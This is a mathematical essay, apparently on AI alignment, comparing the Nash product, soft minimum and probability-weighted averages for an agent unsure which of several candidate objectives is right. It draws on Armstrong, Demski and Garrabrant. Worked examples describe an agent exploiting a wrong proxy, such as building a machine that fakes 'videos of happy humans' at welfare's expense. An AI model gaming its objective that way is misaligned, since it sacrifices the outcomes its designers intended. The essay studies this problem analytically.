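A function is *Lipschitz* if its slope never exceeds some fixed bound. Proofs about learning algorithms often rely on this property because it limits how much an error in the estimates can change the function's value. *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* (2026), for instance, assumes it to bound its algorithm's losses.

For gains between 0 and 1, the plain product is Lipschitz, since its slope in one gain is the product of the others. The geometric mean is not Lipschitz, since with two candidates its slope in g_1 is ½√(g_2/g_1), which grows without limit as g_1 approaches zero. The two formulas rank known outcomes identically, but one can be much harder than the other for a learner judged by its total shortfall in score.

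Zhang, Deo-Campo Vuong and Luo (2024), in *No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization*, quantified the difference between the product and the geometric mean for a learner that repeatedly picks one of K actions and sees only what that action gives each of N agents. The learner's *regret* is its total shortfall over T rounds compared with the best fixed strategy. Earlier algorithms achieved regret of order √T for the product. For the geometric mean, Zhang and colleagues prove that the best possible rate is T^((N−1)/N), up to logarithmic factors. The two rates are the same for two agents. These rates imply that with ten agents, halving the average regret per round takes about 1,000 times as many rounds under the geometric mean, but only four times as many under the product.

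In the hard case in the proof, every agent but one gets 1 whatever the learner does. For the remaining agent, one action has an expected reward of K/T and the others give nothing. With ten agents, ten actions and 10,000 rounds, the good action is worth 0.001, and the learner can't reliably find it in time. Choosing at random gives that agent 0.0001, a loss that is small on a scale from 0 to 1 but is 90% of what the agent could have had. The product falls by only 0.0009, but the geometric mean falls from 0.50 to 0.40 (these numbers are a derivation).

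The algorithm reaches the best rate because the optimistic margin it adds to each estimate is narrower when the estimated reward is low. This is justified because a reward between 0 and 1 with a low average also has a low variance. For ten agents, the analysis gives a rate of T^0.9 with this margin, and T^0.95 with one that depends only on the number of observations. The analysis treats two cases separately. If some agent's expected reward is below a threshold, the geometric mean is also low, which limits the possible error. Otherwise, the slope of the geometric mean is bounded.

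Zhang and colleagues get regret of order √(KT log T) when the learner sees what every action would have given, even if an opponent chooses the rewards. They add a penalty equal to minus the sum of the logarithms of the action probabilities, which keeps each probability away from zero. The regret then depends on each slope multiplied by the corresponding probability, and these products stay bounded even where the slopes do not. But the missing slope bound is not the only difficulty, because if an opponent chooses the rewards and the learner sees only its own action's results, no algorithm can make the average loss approach zero for either the geometric mean or the product.

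The product can also look hard to learn, mostly because multiplying large gains makes the score itself large. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal and Gan, 2023) studies n agents whose values can each reach H, the number of steps in an episode. Its regret bound grows with H^(n+1) for the product and with H² for the minimum. The product can be as large as H^n, and dividing its regret bound by this maximum leaves a bound that grows with nH (a derivation).

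### When one candidate cannot gain

Suppose we add a third reading of the videos to the running example, "make the people in these videos happy at the moment of filming". The agent can't change the past, so this candidate's gain is zero under every plan. The product is then also zero for every plan, so an agent that maximizes it has no reason to prefer using its 100 units well over wasting them.

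The hard minimum has the same problem, because no plan raises the smallest gain above zero. The soft minimum avoids it, because a gain of zero adds the constant exp(0) = 1 inside the logarithm, which doesn't change how plans rank. At β = 0.1, the agent therefore still spends 98.6 units on welfare (a derivation).

Lotteries prevent the less extreme failures. If each candidate can gain in some outcome that leaves nobody below the baseline, an even lottery over those outcomes gives every candidate a positive expected gain (a derivation). Without lotteries, the product may be zero for every outcome even though each candidate could gain in some outcome. *Maximum Nash Welfare and Other Stories About EFX* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three people and three indivisible goods. The first two people want only the first good, and the third person wants the other two.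 Someone always gets nothing of value, so the product is always zero, and a sensible allocation scores no higher than one that gives everything to the third person.

### Negative gains and opposed candidates

Two negative numbers multiply to a positive one. If a plan lowers welfare by 200 points and footage by 5,000, the product is 1,000,000, four times the value for the even split. The agent therefore considers only options that leave every candidate at or above the baseline, a rule that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also apply to moral theories. Among these options, the product is positive only if every candidate is strictly above the baseline.

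This restriction gives every candidate a veto, whatever its weight. A plan that produced 10,000 points of footage and lowered welfare by 0.01 would be excluded even if the designers gave welfare a probability of one in a million. Noise can also exclude a good plan, because a slight underestimate can make a small gain appear negative.

If two candidates are exact opposites, so that g_2 = −g_1, no option improves on the baseline for both. The only permitted options are those that leave both gains at zero. The soft minimum remains defined everywhere in this case:

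S = −(1/β) log(exp(−βg_1) + exp(βg_1)).

The sum inside the logarithm is smallest at g_1 = 0, so maximising the soft minimum also gives the baseline. This relies on equal units and equal weights. If gaining one point on the first candidate means losing 100 on the second, maximising the soft minimum with β = 0.1 gives gains of about −0.46 and 46. If the units match but the designers put probabilities of 90% and 10% inside the logarithm, the maximum with the same β is 11 points from the baseline, towards the likelier candidate (both derivations). Maximising the product still gives the baseline in both cases.

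A candidate that opposes another can do a lot of damage on a longer list. If "make as few videos of happy humans as possible" joins welfare and footage, any footage violates the new candidate's veto, so the agent can make none and footage can't gain. A list that includes every conceivable reading of the designers' wishes will probably contain many such pairs.

### Floors and shifted logarithms

A common repair is a *floor*, where the agent replaces any gain below some ε with ε. This keeps the score finite and limits the slope of the logarithm to 1/ε. *Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the same limit, for values that are at least ε, to conclude that errors in N values change the sum of logs by at most N/ε times the largest error.

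However, the agent doesn't care how badly a candidate does once its gain is below the floor. In the running example, a floor of 30 points gives an all-footage plan a score of 30 × 10,000 = 300,000, which beats the even split, so welfare gets nothing. A floor is even worse when the candidates are opposed. If g_1 can range from −50 to 50 and ε = 1, the baseline scores 1 × 1 and either extreme scores 50 × 1, so the agent goes to an extreme and has no preference about which (derivations).

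Another fix replaces log g with log(1 + g/s) for some positive s. Its slope is 1/(g + s), which never exceeds 1/s for gains of zero or more. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) similarly adds a constant to every value before taking the logarithm. A candidate that can't gain contributes log 1 = 0, so it no longer makes all plans score the same. If two candidates are exact opposites and have the same s, the product of their shifted gains is s² − g_1², which is largest when g_1 = 0, so the agent stays at the baseline.

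Since log(1 + g/s) = log(g + s) − log s, this formula ranks outcomes exactly as the Nash product would if the baseline were s points lower. It therefore has the same drawback as a very low baseline. When s is much larger than the gains, log(1 + g/s) is close to g/s, so the agent is in effect maximizing a sum again, with each candidate's gain weighted by 1/s.

Both repairs keep the product's invariance to units only if the constant changes with the candidate's units. *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Public Goods* (Fain, Munagala and Shah, 2018) ensures this by scaling each agent's utilities so that the best single item is worth 1 before adding a constant. The table shows how many units of resources welfare gets when one unit buys 100 points of footage, and when it buys 0.1 points because each point is larger. All the table's figures are derivations.

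| Rule | 100 footage points per unit | 0.1 footage points per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash product | 50 | 50 |
| Floor of 30 points | 0 | 100 |
| Floor at 10% of each maximum | 50 | 50 |
| Shift s of 10 points | 45 | 95 |
| Shift s of 10% of each maximum | 50 | 50 |

A shift also weakens the guaranteed share. Without one, every candidate is guaranteed 1/n of its maximum. If s is a fraction ℓ of each candidate's maximum, the same argument guarantees only (1 − ℓ(n − 1))/n (derived here). For two candidates, a 10% shift lowers the guarantee from 50% to 45%. For 1,000 candidates, the guarantee disappears once the shift exceeds about 0.1%.

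Fain and colleagues describe an example in which giving up some of this protection looks attractive. There are 100 decisions, each with two alternatives, and 200 agents. Each agent in the first group cares about one decision and gets 1 point if it goes to the first alternative. Each agent in the second group gets 1 point from every second alternative chosen and 0.01 from every first. Choosing the second alternative even once leaves someone in the first group with zero, so maximizing the product means choosing the first every time, which gives everyone 1 point. With a shift of 1, maximizing the product means choosing the second every time, which gives each agent in the second group 100 points and the first group nothing.

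Fain and colleagues consider this arguably fairer, because half the agents agree and the other half all want different things. This argument is weaker for candidate objectives, since the right one may be among the hundred that get nothing. Lotteries do better here than a shift. With lotteries and no shift, maximizing the product gives each agent in the first group about 0.5 points and each in the second about 50, roughly half of what each could have (a derivation).

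Shifts also make computation easier. *Approximations for Allocating Indivisible Items with Concave-Additive Valuations* (Kell and Sun, 2021) gives a fast algorithm that comes within a factor of about 1.061 of the best shifted score when each agent's shift equals the value of their favourite item. For the unshifted problem with unequal weights, the best factor known at the time grew with the number of agents.

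### Dropping a candidate or lowering the baseline

Dropping a candidate that can't gain under any permitted option solves the problem of filming in the past. It also keeps the invariance to units, since a zero gain is zero in any units. But the cutoff is abrupt. If the agent could raise the third candidate by a millionth of a point per unit of resources, maximizing the product would mean spending a third of the budget on that candidate, so an estimation error can decide whether it gets a third or nothing.

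Without lotteries, different options may leave different candidates at zero. Amanatidis and colleagues first maximize the number of agents with a positive value, then the product of those agents' values. In a choice between gains of (100, 0) and (0, 10,000), each option benefits one candidate, so the second step compares 100 points of welfare with 10,000 points of footage and picks footage. Measuring footage in units a thousand times larger would reverse the choice (a derivation). Fain and colleagues first fix a largest possible set of agents who can all gain, then maximize the product for that set. This avoids comparing different units, but it doesn't determine whether to keep welfare or footage here.

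A lower baseline can make room for compromise between opposed candidates. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that when two theories rank two options in opposite orders, the Nash solution from the anti-utopia point (each theory's worst available result) is a lottery weighted by credence. If the first candidate's gains range from −20 to 80 and it has 80% of the credence, its expected gain is 60, which is 80% of the way up the range. The result doesn't depend on units as long as the designers specify the new baseline as an outcome or as the anti-utopia point, rather than as a fixed number of points. However, a candidate can now end up below the original baseline, which may have been meant to protect it.

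If noise is the only concern, a small shift is enough. Designers could set s for each candidate to the typical standard error of its gain, which rescales with the gain when the units change (a derivation). An error of one standard error then changes the logarithm by at most about 1, even at a gain of zero, and the shift barely affects large gains. For the welfare gain of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.05, the error in the logarithm falls from about 0.5 to 0.33. The method works only for errors that designers can estimate, and an ordinary standard error does not include the chance that a proxy stops tracking its goal under hard optimization.

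## Lotteries and the case for a probability-weighted average

When results depend on chance, an agent can combine the candidates' gains in two orders. It can average each candidate's gain over the possible outcomes and then multiply the averages, as Nash did, or it can multiply the gains within each outcome and then average the products. The two orders can give different results. A fair coin flip between gains of (1, 0) and (0, 1) has expected gains of (0.5, 0.5), whose product is 0.25. But the product of the actual gains is zero however the coin lands, so the average product is zero.

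### Multiplying before or after averaging

Researchers in reinforcement learning call the first order *scalarized expected returns* and the second *expected scalarized returns*. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) recommends the first for policies that run many times while rewards accumulate, and the second when a single run matters most. An agent that flips the coin every morning for a year serves each candidate on about half the days, but if it flips the coin only once, before an irreversible choice, one candidate ends up with nothing.

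*It's a matter of timescale* (2026) describes a third order, which scores the rewards at every time step and adds up the scores. This suits cases where a momentary combination is dangerous in itself, but it is a poor way to hedge between objectives. If the agent with 100 units spends one unit a day, alternating between welfare and footage, the gains after 100 days are 50 and 5,000, the same as under the even split. But each day one of the gains is zero, so the daily products add up to zero (a derivation).

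Fan and colleagues use the second order, taking the geometric mean within each outcome and then averaging over outcomes. They prove that finding even an approximately optimal policy is then computationally intractable, including in problems small enough to list every state in a table.

The second order also requires choosing between the product, the geometric mean and the sum of logs, because their averages rank lotteries differently. For example, one option might give certain gains of (2, 2) and another a coin flip between (1, 1) and (3, 3). The average product is higher for the coin flip, at 5 versus 4, the average geometric mean is 2 for both, and the average sum of logs is higher for the certain gains, at 1.39 versus 1.10 (derivations).

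A more serious problem is that averaging within outcomes can reject a plan that is better for every candidate. Flipping a coin to decide whether all 100 units go to welfare or to footage gives expected gains of 50 and 5,000. A wasteful plan that spends 10 units on each and throws away the other 80 gives 10 and 1,000 for certain. All three versions rank the wasteful plan higher, although the coin flip gives five times the expected gain whichever candidate is right (a derivation). If the candidates are genuine utility functions, their expected gains already reflect any aversion to risk, so the designers have no reason to want the wasteful plan.

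### The independence axiom

Multiplying expected gains avoids this problem, but it violates an axiom of expected utility theory. Under the *independence axiom*, an agent prefers lottery p to lottery q exactly when it prefers a mixture of p and r to the same mixture of q and r, for any third lottery r and any positive probability of getting p or q. If an agent that satisfies the axiom is indifferent between two options, a coin flip between them is as good to it as either.

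The table shows how several rules score the coin flip and its two components, with β = 1 for the soft minimum (all derivations).

| Rule | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of expected gains | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Product of expected gains | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Soft minimum of expected gains | −0.31 | −0.31 | −0.19 |
| Average of the product in each outcome | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the soft minimum in each outcome | −0.31 | −0.31 | −0.31 |

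The product and the soft minimum of expected gains both rank the coin flip above either component, which no expected-utility maximizer can do.

*Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) discusses the theorem that makes this conflict unavoidable. Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if a group and its members all satisfy the expected utility axioms, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. A rule that multiplies gains must therefore violate one of these conditions. Multiplying expected gains violates the independence axiom, while multiplying the gains within each outcome and then averaging across outcomes violates the indifference condition.

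Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's use of the independence axiom in 1967. If a government has one indivisible good and two people with equal claims to it, flipping a coin seems better than giving the good to one of them outright, because it gives both a fair chance. Diamond's objection does not depend on using a product. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* formulates very weak notions of this kind of fairness and finds that they too are inconsistent with the axiom.

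Epstein and Segal replace independence with two weaker conditions. A coin flip between two equally good lotteries must be strictly better than either if some people prefer one and some the other. And if two lotteries are equally good, swapping the weights in a mixture of them must make no difference. With their other conditions, this leaves only rules that are quadratic in people's expected utilities. The equally weighted product of two positive gains is quadratic, so it qualifies, but a product of three is not. For example, (1, 1, 4) and (2, 2, 1) both have a product of 4, but mixing them with weights of one-quarter and three-quarters gives a product of 5.36, and swapping the weights gives 5.08 (derived here).

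Fairness is a weak reason for an agent with several candidate objectives to want a coin flip, because an objective such as "make videos of happy humans" has no claim to a fair chance, as a person can. Suppose the designers consider welfare and videos equally likely to be the right objective. If the agent puts everything into welfare, there is a 50% chance that the right objective gets its maximum and a 50% chance that it gets nothing. The odds are the same if the agent flips a coin to choose which objective gets everything (a derivation). But the product of expected gains is zero for putting everything into welfare and 250,000 for the coin flip. It is also 250,000 for an even split, which gives the right objective half its maximum for certain.

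### Garrabrant's defence

Garrabrant accepts that maximizing a product of expected gains violates the independence axiom, but rejects the axiom. In Garrabrant's example, a married couple must decide where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta, but Bob prefers Boston strongly enough that they would choose it. Then Bob learns that he has an 80% chance of a job in California, which he would like much more than either city. They plan to move to California if he gets the job and to Atlanta if he doesn't, because Bob already does so well in the California case.

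In the story, the gains for Bob and Alice could be (1, 3) in Atlanta, (4, 1) in Boston and (10, 1.5) in California. The product is higher for Boston than for Atlanta, 4 to 3. With an 80% chance of California, the expected gains are (8.2, 1.8) if Atlanta is the fallback and (8.8, 1.4) if Boston is, so the product is now higher with Atlanta, 14.8 to 12.3. The ranking also reverses under a soft minimum with β = 1 (derivations).

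Once the job falls through, an outsider could try to exploit the couple by offering to switch them from Atlanta to Boston for a penny. Garrabrant argues that they would refuse to pay to undo their own plan, because they still count the California outcome that might have happened.

*On The Independence Axiom*, a forum essay, connects this reply to Peter Hammond's 1988 theorem. Under the theorem, an agent must satisfy independence if it always carries out its plans and bases each later choice only on what is still possible. An agent can give up the second condition without becoming exploitable by choosing a plan in advance and keeping to it, which the philosopher Edward McClennen calls *resolute choice*.

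An agent that recalculates instead can make every candidate worse off. Suppose it will choose between gains of (10, 10) and (25, 2) if a fair coin lands heads, and between (10, 10) and (2, 25) if it lands tails. After either result, the product favours (10, 10). But a plan to take the unequal option whichever way the coin lands has expected gains of (13.5, 13.5), which is better for both candidates (a derivation).

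Harsanyi raised a related objection to Diamond. If a coin flip is better than giving the good to one person, it should also be better to flip again after the first result, and so on forever. Epstein and Segal answer that the first flip has already given both people their chance. In their example, the product of expected utilities is maximized by flipping a coin for an indivisible unit of health and splitting two units of money equally. Suppose this plan leaves the winner with a utility of 12 and the loser with 2. Maximizing the product again after the flip would move all the money to the loser, which changes the utilities to 10 and 3 and raises the product from 24 to 30. To keep to the plan, the decision-maker has to maximize u_1·u_2 + 12u_1 + 2u_2 instead, where person 1 is the winner. The extra terms come from the utilities of 2 and 12 that persons 1 and 2 would have had if the coin had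 landed the other way.

One reply to Garrabrant is that the couple can still maximize expected utility. Their combined utility can depend on whether Bob got a job offer, so that Atlanta is worth more after a lost chance of California than otherwise. For instance, dividing Bob's gains by 8.2 and Alice's by 1.8 and adding the results gives 2.05 for California, 1.79 for Atlanta and 1.04 for Boston (a derivation). An ordinary expected-utility maximizer with these values would follow the couple's plan.

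But if any difference in circumstances can change an outcome's utility, independence no longer rules anything out. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz discusses proposed limits on which differences count, including John Broome's view that two outcomes are different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Schwarz disagrees, because an agent may irrationally prefer one of two outcomes and even pay for it, and its utility function should reflect that preference.

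The reply has a drawback for candidate objectives under either view. If the objective is "make humans happy", 100 points of welfare are worth the same whether they came from a coin flip or a direct choice. Designers who value the two cases differently are adding a concern for fairness between candidates that neither candidate includes.

### Armstrong's case for an average

In 2021, a year before he suggested a sum of logarithms in the podcast interview, Armstrong argued that a probability-weighted average of utility functions can do whatever a minimum does, and do it better. His argument has four steps:

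1. Designers who choose a minimum over an average must have some reason to expect the average to do badly.
2. That reason is information about a trade-off. It identifies a problem and raises the question of how much would be worth paying to avoid it.
3. The designers can build this information into the average, by changing the candidate utility functions or their probabilities.
4. The improved average handles the problem and can still weigh it against other gains, whereas the minimum ignores other gains.

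Armstrong says that he has not fully proven this. In his illustration, the designers know every variable that might matter, but not which ones do. Some variables are valuable roughly in proportion to their amount. Others are necessary, such as the existence of conscious minds. If a necessary variable that matters falls to zero or below, the first group loses all its value. A third kind, such as suffering on a scale where lower is worse, adds −e^(−v) to utility, where v is the variable's level. This term becomes enormously negative as v falls.

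Suppose n of the N possibly necessary variables are necessary. Losing one of the N variables multiplies the expected value of the first group by 1 − n/N. The minimum over all the possible utility functions treats every one of the N variables as necessary. Armstrong imagines a case with a trillion trillion variables, only one of which matters. An agent maximizing the average would risk losing one variable in return for a decent gain elsewhere, but an agent maximizing the minimum never would.

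When there are no lotteries, step 3 works exactly for both rules, because the Nash product ranks outcomes by a weighted sum of log g_i and the soft minimum by a weighted sum of −exp(−βg_i). The term for suffering is already a soft minimum with β = 1 (a derivation). Designers can therefore use either rule as an average, provided they believe its curve describes how much the gains are worth. For the logarithm, they must believe that going from 1 to 2 points of welfare is as valuable as going from 50 to 100. With lotteries, the average applies the curve within each outcome, so it cannot reproduce the preference for coin flips.

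In another essay, *All I know is Goodhart*, Armstrong shows how step 3 might work with very little information. An agent knows a proxy V, but the true utility is V + W, where W is an unknown error. If W and −W are equally likely, the errors cancel and the agent simply maximizes V. If the designers also know that maximizing V would be worse than some default policy, they can rule out more of the possible errors on one side than on the other. The average error is then no longer zero, so the agent no longer maximizes V alone.

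A commenter objected that the agent may just find a different policy that also scores very highly on V. For example, suppose the default policy has a value of 0 and no error, while policies A and B score 100 and 99 on the proxy, each with an independent error of either +150 or −150. If the agent learns that A is worse than the default, it knows that A's true value is −50. But it has learned nothing about B, so it switches to B, whose true value has a 50% chance of being −51 (a derivation). Information helps only as far as the designers know which policies it applies to, and step 3 doesn't guarantee that they do.

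### Giving up everything for a tiny chance

In Armstrong's most damaging case against the minimum, a necessary variable is already negative. The ordinary valuable variables are then worth nothing in the worst case, so an agent that maximizes the minimum would let them fall from any level to just above zero in exchange for an infinitesimal chance of making the negative variable positive.

We can test the Nash product and the soft minimum on a similar choice. Suppose welfare is stuck at a gain of zero while footage has a gain of 10,000 points. The agent can accept a one-in-a-million chance of adding 1 point of welfare, but doing so lowers the footage gain. The table applies each rule to expected gains to show how low the footage gain could go before the agent refused (all derivations).

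| Rule | Lowest footage gain the agent would accept |
|---|---|
| Plain sum | just under 10,000 |
| Average with 98% probability on welfare | just under 10,000 |
| Sum of log(1 + g/s), s = 10 | about 9,999.999 |
| Soft minimum, β = 0.1 | about 161 |
| Hard minimum | anything above 0 |
| Nash product | anything above 0 |

The product fails as badly as the hard minimum, but only because welfare starts at exactly zero. If welfare started at 0.01 points, the same chance would raise its expected gain by 0.01%, and the agent would give up only about 1 point of footage for that chance. A shifted logarithm avoids the problem even at zero.

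The soft minimum leaves 161 points of footage. It would leave the same number if the starting total were a billion, so the possible loss of footage is also unlimited.

An average can behave the same way. If the agent maximizes the average of −exp(−0.1g_i) with equal probabilities, it accepts any footage gain above about 162 (also a derivation). This curve levels off, so footage beyond a few hundred points is worth almost nothing. Armstrong's average avoids the problem because its ordinary valuable variables have constant returns. The important question is therefore whether large gains really lose their value, which averaging the candidates doesn't settle.

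### When Goodhart effects are tolerable

Armstrong also argues that single-minded optimization is sometimes correct. In *When Goodharting is optimal*, the robot that is unsure which of two squares earns reward would waste turns in the middle if it moved back and forth. Before anyone knows which reward function is likelier, both therefore give a higher expected value to choosing one square and staying there. Armstrong concludes that people fear this behaviour because they know something about the right objective that the set-up leaves out. His conditions for not worrying too much are:

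- the agent maximizes a probability-weighted mix, not just the likeliest candidate;
- the right objective is among the candidates, and its probability is not unduly low;
- the candidates are normalized to a common scale;
- if the right objective has diminishing returns, the agent's model includes them.

Armstrong thinks the second condition is the hardest to ensure. Learning systems often favour simple explanations, and a proxy is usually simpler than the objective it stands in for. For example, "make videos of happy humans" is simpler than "make humans happy" because it requires a definition of a video rather than of happiness.

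The fourth condition reflects Armstrong's view that a universe with twice as much friendship and no fun is much worse than one with both. But the protection depends heavily on how fast returns diminish. Suppose the candidates are on a common scale and welfare has a probability of 10%. With logarithmic returns to both kinds of spending, the average gives welfare 10 of the 100 units, and with square-root returns about 1.2. If each candidate's value grows as spending to the power 0.9, welfare gets less than a ten-millionth of a unit (derivations).

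A commenter pointed out that the exact shape of the curve might be hard to infer. Averaging over several possible curves may not help, because those that level off slowly reach the largest values and would probably dominate the average. The suggested answer was to normalize these curves too, but that makes the result depend even more on the choice of normalization.

If the conditions fail, Armstrong expects less harm when there are gains from trade between the candidates or when the boundary of the feasible set is rounded, so that a compromise scores well on every candidate. He considers a flat boundary, as in the running example, worse because a small error can move the agent from one extreme to the other.

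### Demski's reply

In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, the AI researcher Abram Demski had already disputed an earlier version of Armstrong's claim. If a somewhat wrong utility function is dangerous to optimize hard, a mixture of several such functions might be too. The mixture may be closer to the truth and tolerate more optimization before it fails, but Demski sees no reason why it would never fail.

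Maximizing expected value is usually considered the best anyone can do under uncertainty. Demski accepts this if the probabilities capture everything the designers know, but no distribution written into a machine is likely to do that. A guarantee of good performance normally requires *realizability*, the assumption that at least one hypothesis is exactly right. Without it, the agent's estimates may be systematically wrong in ways that more evidence does not correct. Demski thinks an agent should also be *calibrated*, meaning that it learns to correct estimates that are regularly too high or too low. Calibration deals with much of regressional Goodhart but not with extremal Goodhart, because the agent has met few extreme cases to learn from.

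Even if the right objective is in the mixture, a modest weight doesn't protect it. Demski estimates that its weight must exceed one half to guarantee it any consideration. The reason is simple when every candidate's utility runs from 0 to 1 (a derivation). Let w be the weight on the right one. Its best outcome scores at least w on the average. An outcome that gives it only u scores at most wu + (1 − w), even if it is perfect for all the others. The agent's choice must therefore satisfy

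u ≥ (2w − 1)/w.

At w = 0.75 this guarantees two-thirds of the maximum, but at w = 0.5 it guarantees nothing. Demski mentions the weighted product as an alternative under which it is never worth reducing one candidate to zero to benefit the others, but expects it to have problems of its own. With lotteries, the weighted product would guarantee the right candidate at least a fraction w of its maximum gain.

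Armstrong replied that the threshold of one half applies only if the right utility function is roughly linear in resources. If utility falls steeply when a key variable is lost, the agent has a strong reason to preserve that variable even at a lower weight. He suggested that the best utility function looks like a smooth minimum of several features, so the best approximation is a smooth minimum of all the features that might matter, with different weights. This soft minimum provides much of the protection against losing a key variable in Armstrong's average.

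Demski agreed that a further assumption was needed, but was unsure about one concerning resources. Another possibility is that plausible hypotheses agree on most things, since they all fit the same data. They agree most about plans like those humans have given feedback on. They vary more about other plans, and an agent searching for the highest average may find an unusual plan that is excellent under most hypotheses and terrible under one.

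The *AISC team report*, from a 2023 research programme, explains that an agent with ideal beliefs does not suffer from regressional Goodhart, because it corrects each proxy score for the likely error before choosing. In one example, the size of the error varies from action to action, and the agent chooses an action with a moderate score over the one with the highest score. An agent whose beliefs are only estimates still maximizes a proxy, in this case for the average it would have computed with ideal beliefs. Adding uncertainty about its own beliefs creates the same problem one level higher.

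Suppose the goal and the error are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, and an agent assumes they always have equal variance. It then expects an option that scores 4 to be worth 2. If the error's variance for that option is really 99 times the goal's, it follows that the option is worth only 0.04 on average. The team still hopes that careful Bayesian reasoning reduces the harm, but doesn't claim to know the correct prior beliefs.

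### Landmines placed by an adversary

A commenter on Armstrong's 2021 post offered a case where the minimum seems right. A vehicle has to cross ground where an opponent has hidden landmines, and every path passes over at least one spot that might be mined. If the driver can predict where the mines are, even only probabilistically, averaging works well. But if the opponent is trying to anticipate the driver, the driver needs game theory and should prepare for the worst distribution of mines.

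Suppose a vehicle must take one of two roads, and one of them has a mine that always explodes. Let the first candidate score 1 if the vehicle would survive a mine on road A, and let the second do the same for road B. Taking road B gives (1, 0), taking road A gives (0, 1), and the lottery is a coin flip between them. A driver who thinks both mine positions are equally likely and averages the two scores is indifferent between the roads, and may always take the same one. An opponent who notices this will mine that road and hit the vehicle every time. Flipping a coin reduces the chance of a hit to one half, wherever the mine is. The minimum, the soft minimum and the product all rank the coin flip above either road, but only if they are computed from expected gains (a derivation).

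Armstrong's argument can accommodate this case by letting the probabilities depend on the driver's policy. If the driver takes road A with probability q and the opponent always mines the likelier road, the risk is the larger of q and 1 − q, which is smallest at q = 1/2. Averaging with these probabilities also recommends the coin flip, but only because the opponent's response turns the average into a minimum. Demski similarly concedes that Bayesian thinking more or less covers reasoning about adversaries, although the simple advice to average over one's uncertainty does not.

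In the happy-humans story, no opponent decides which objective is right after seeing the agent's policy. Demski argues, however, that an adversary can also represent the wish to do well under every possibility, and that a rich enough hypothesis space may contain hypotheses that behave like adversaries. Demski's preferred example of a randomized response is *quantilization*, in which an agent picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of a set of ordinary actions. Unlike the product and the soft minimum, quantilization limits how hard the agent optimizes.

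## Whether an optimizer can exploit a wrong candidate

An agent that maximizes a Nash product or a soft minimum may find a plan that scores far higher under one candidate objective than any plan the designers considered. If that candidate is wrong, the high score has no value, and the harm depends on how much the agent would give up under the right objective to get it.

Suppose welfare is the right objective in the running example, and the footage objective can be exploited. Ordinary filming still yields 100 points per unit, but 99 units are enough to build a machine that automatically generates videos of happy people, which raises the footage gain to 1,000,000. That leaves one unit for welfare. All figures for this machine are derivations.

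| Plan | Welfare gain | Footage gain | Product | Soft minimum, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 50 | 5,000 | 250,000 | 50.0 |
| 98.6 units on welfare | 98.6 | 145 | about 14,250 | 98.5 |
| Machine | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1.0 |

Without lotteries, an agent that maximizes the product builds the machine. Compared with the even split, welfare falls by a factor of 50 and footage rises by a factor of 200, so the product rises by a factor of 4. Any footage gain above 250,000 would have been enough for the agent to build it. The product protected against near-zero gains only because footage had a ceiling, and the machine raises that ceiling a hundredfold.

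An agent that maximizes the soft minimum ignores the machine and keeps welfare near 98.6. With welfare at 1, raising footage from 145 to 1,000,000 adds less than 0.00001 points to the score.

jimrandomh (2011), in *Value Stability and Aggregation*, calls this kind of fault *divergence*, where one part of a utility function takes a much larger value than its designers expected. The essay blames plain addition for letting one broken part overpower the rest. Multiplication has the same weakness, although the fault has to be larger.

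### Rescaling and capping

Giving footage smaller numbers does not help, because changing the units does not change the ratio between two options' products. If the designers count footage in millions of points, the machine scores 1 and the even split scores 0.25, so the machine still wins by a factor of four.

Changing the units can make the soft minimum perform worse. Suppose footage points are 10,000 times larger, so that a unit of ordinary filming yields 0.01 points and the machine yields 100. Without the machine, the agent would spend 46.6 units on welfare, for a score of 0.43. The machine scores 1.00, so the agent builds it and welfare falls to 1. Ordinary filming can never produce more than 1 point in these units, so footage looks neglected, and only the machine can raise it much. Even an agent maximizing the hard minimum would build the machine, because it would score 1 with the machine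 and 0.99 without it.

A *cap* replaces any gain above some limit C with C. Unlike a change of units, it changes the ratios between plans. If the designers cap footage at 10,000, the most that ordinary filming can produce, the machine's Nash product drops to 10,000 and the even split wins easily. Any cap between 5,000 and 250,000 gives the same result. With a cap below 5,000, the agent films until it reaches the limit and spends the rest on welfare, so a cap of 1,000 points leaves 90 units for welfare.

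Like a floor, a cap has to be rescaled when the units change, and if footage was the right objective after all, the agent forgoes nearly a million points. The designers also need to know roughly where the scores stop being trustworthy. In a comment on jimrandomh's essay, Will_Sawin suggested estimating how much a given score is really worth on average. If objectives sometimes break, a moderate score is probably about right, but a huge one may well come from a fault, so the estimate stays close to the score at first and then falls towards zero as scores grow. In the example, if the designers think there is a 90% chance that a footage score of 1,000,000 is worthless, the expected gain is 100,000 and the agent leaves the machine alone. The chance has to exceed 75% for the agent to do so, and designers have little experience of such extreme plans to base that probability on.

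### What lotteries change

If the agent can use lotteries, the feasible set of expected gains is convex, so maximizing the Nash product guarantees every candidate at least 1/n of its maximum expected gain M_i.

With the machine available, the product of expected gains is largest under a lottery in which the agent spends everything on welfare with a probability of 49.5% and builds the machine with a probability of 50.5%. Expected welfare is 50, half the maximum, and expected footage is about 505,000. The probabilities would be the same if the machine made a billion points of footage instead of a million, so welfare's protection no longer depends on the size of the exploit, as it did without lotteries.

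However, the guarantee covers only the average. The agent draws once, and in about half the cases welfare ends up at 1. This is the worst that the guarantee permits. If a candidate expects at least M/n and can never get more than M, its chance of getting more than a fraction c of M is at least

(1/n − c)/(1 − c).

For two candidates and c = 0.01, that is 49.5%, exactly as in the example. For ten candidates it is about 9% (a derivation).

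The wrong candidate has the same guarantee as the right one. Footage must reach at least half of its maximum of 1,000,000, and only the machine can supply that much. So the rule that secures half of the possible welfare also requires the agent to build the machine about half the time.

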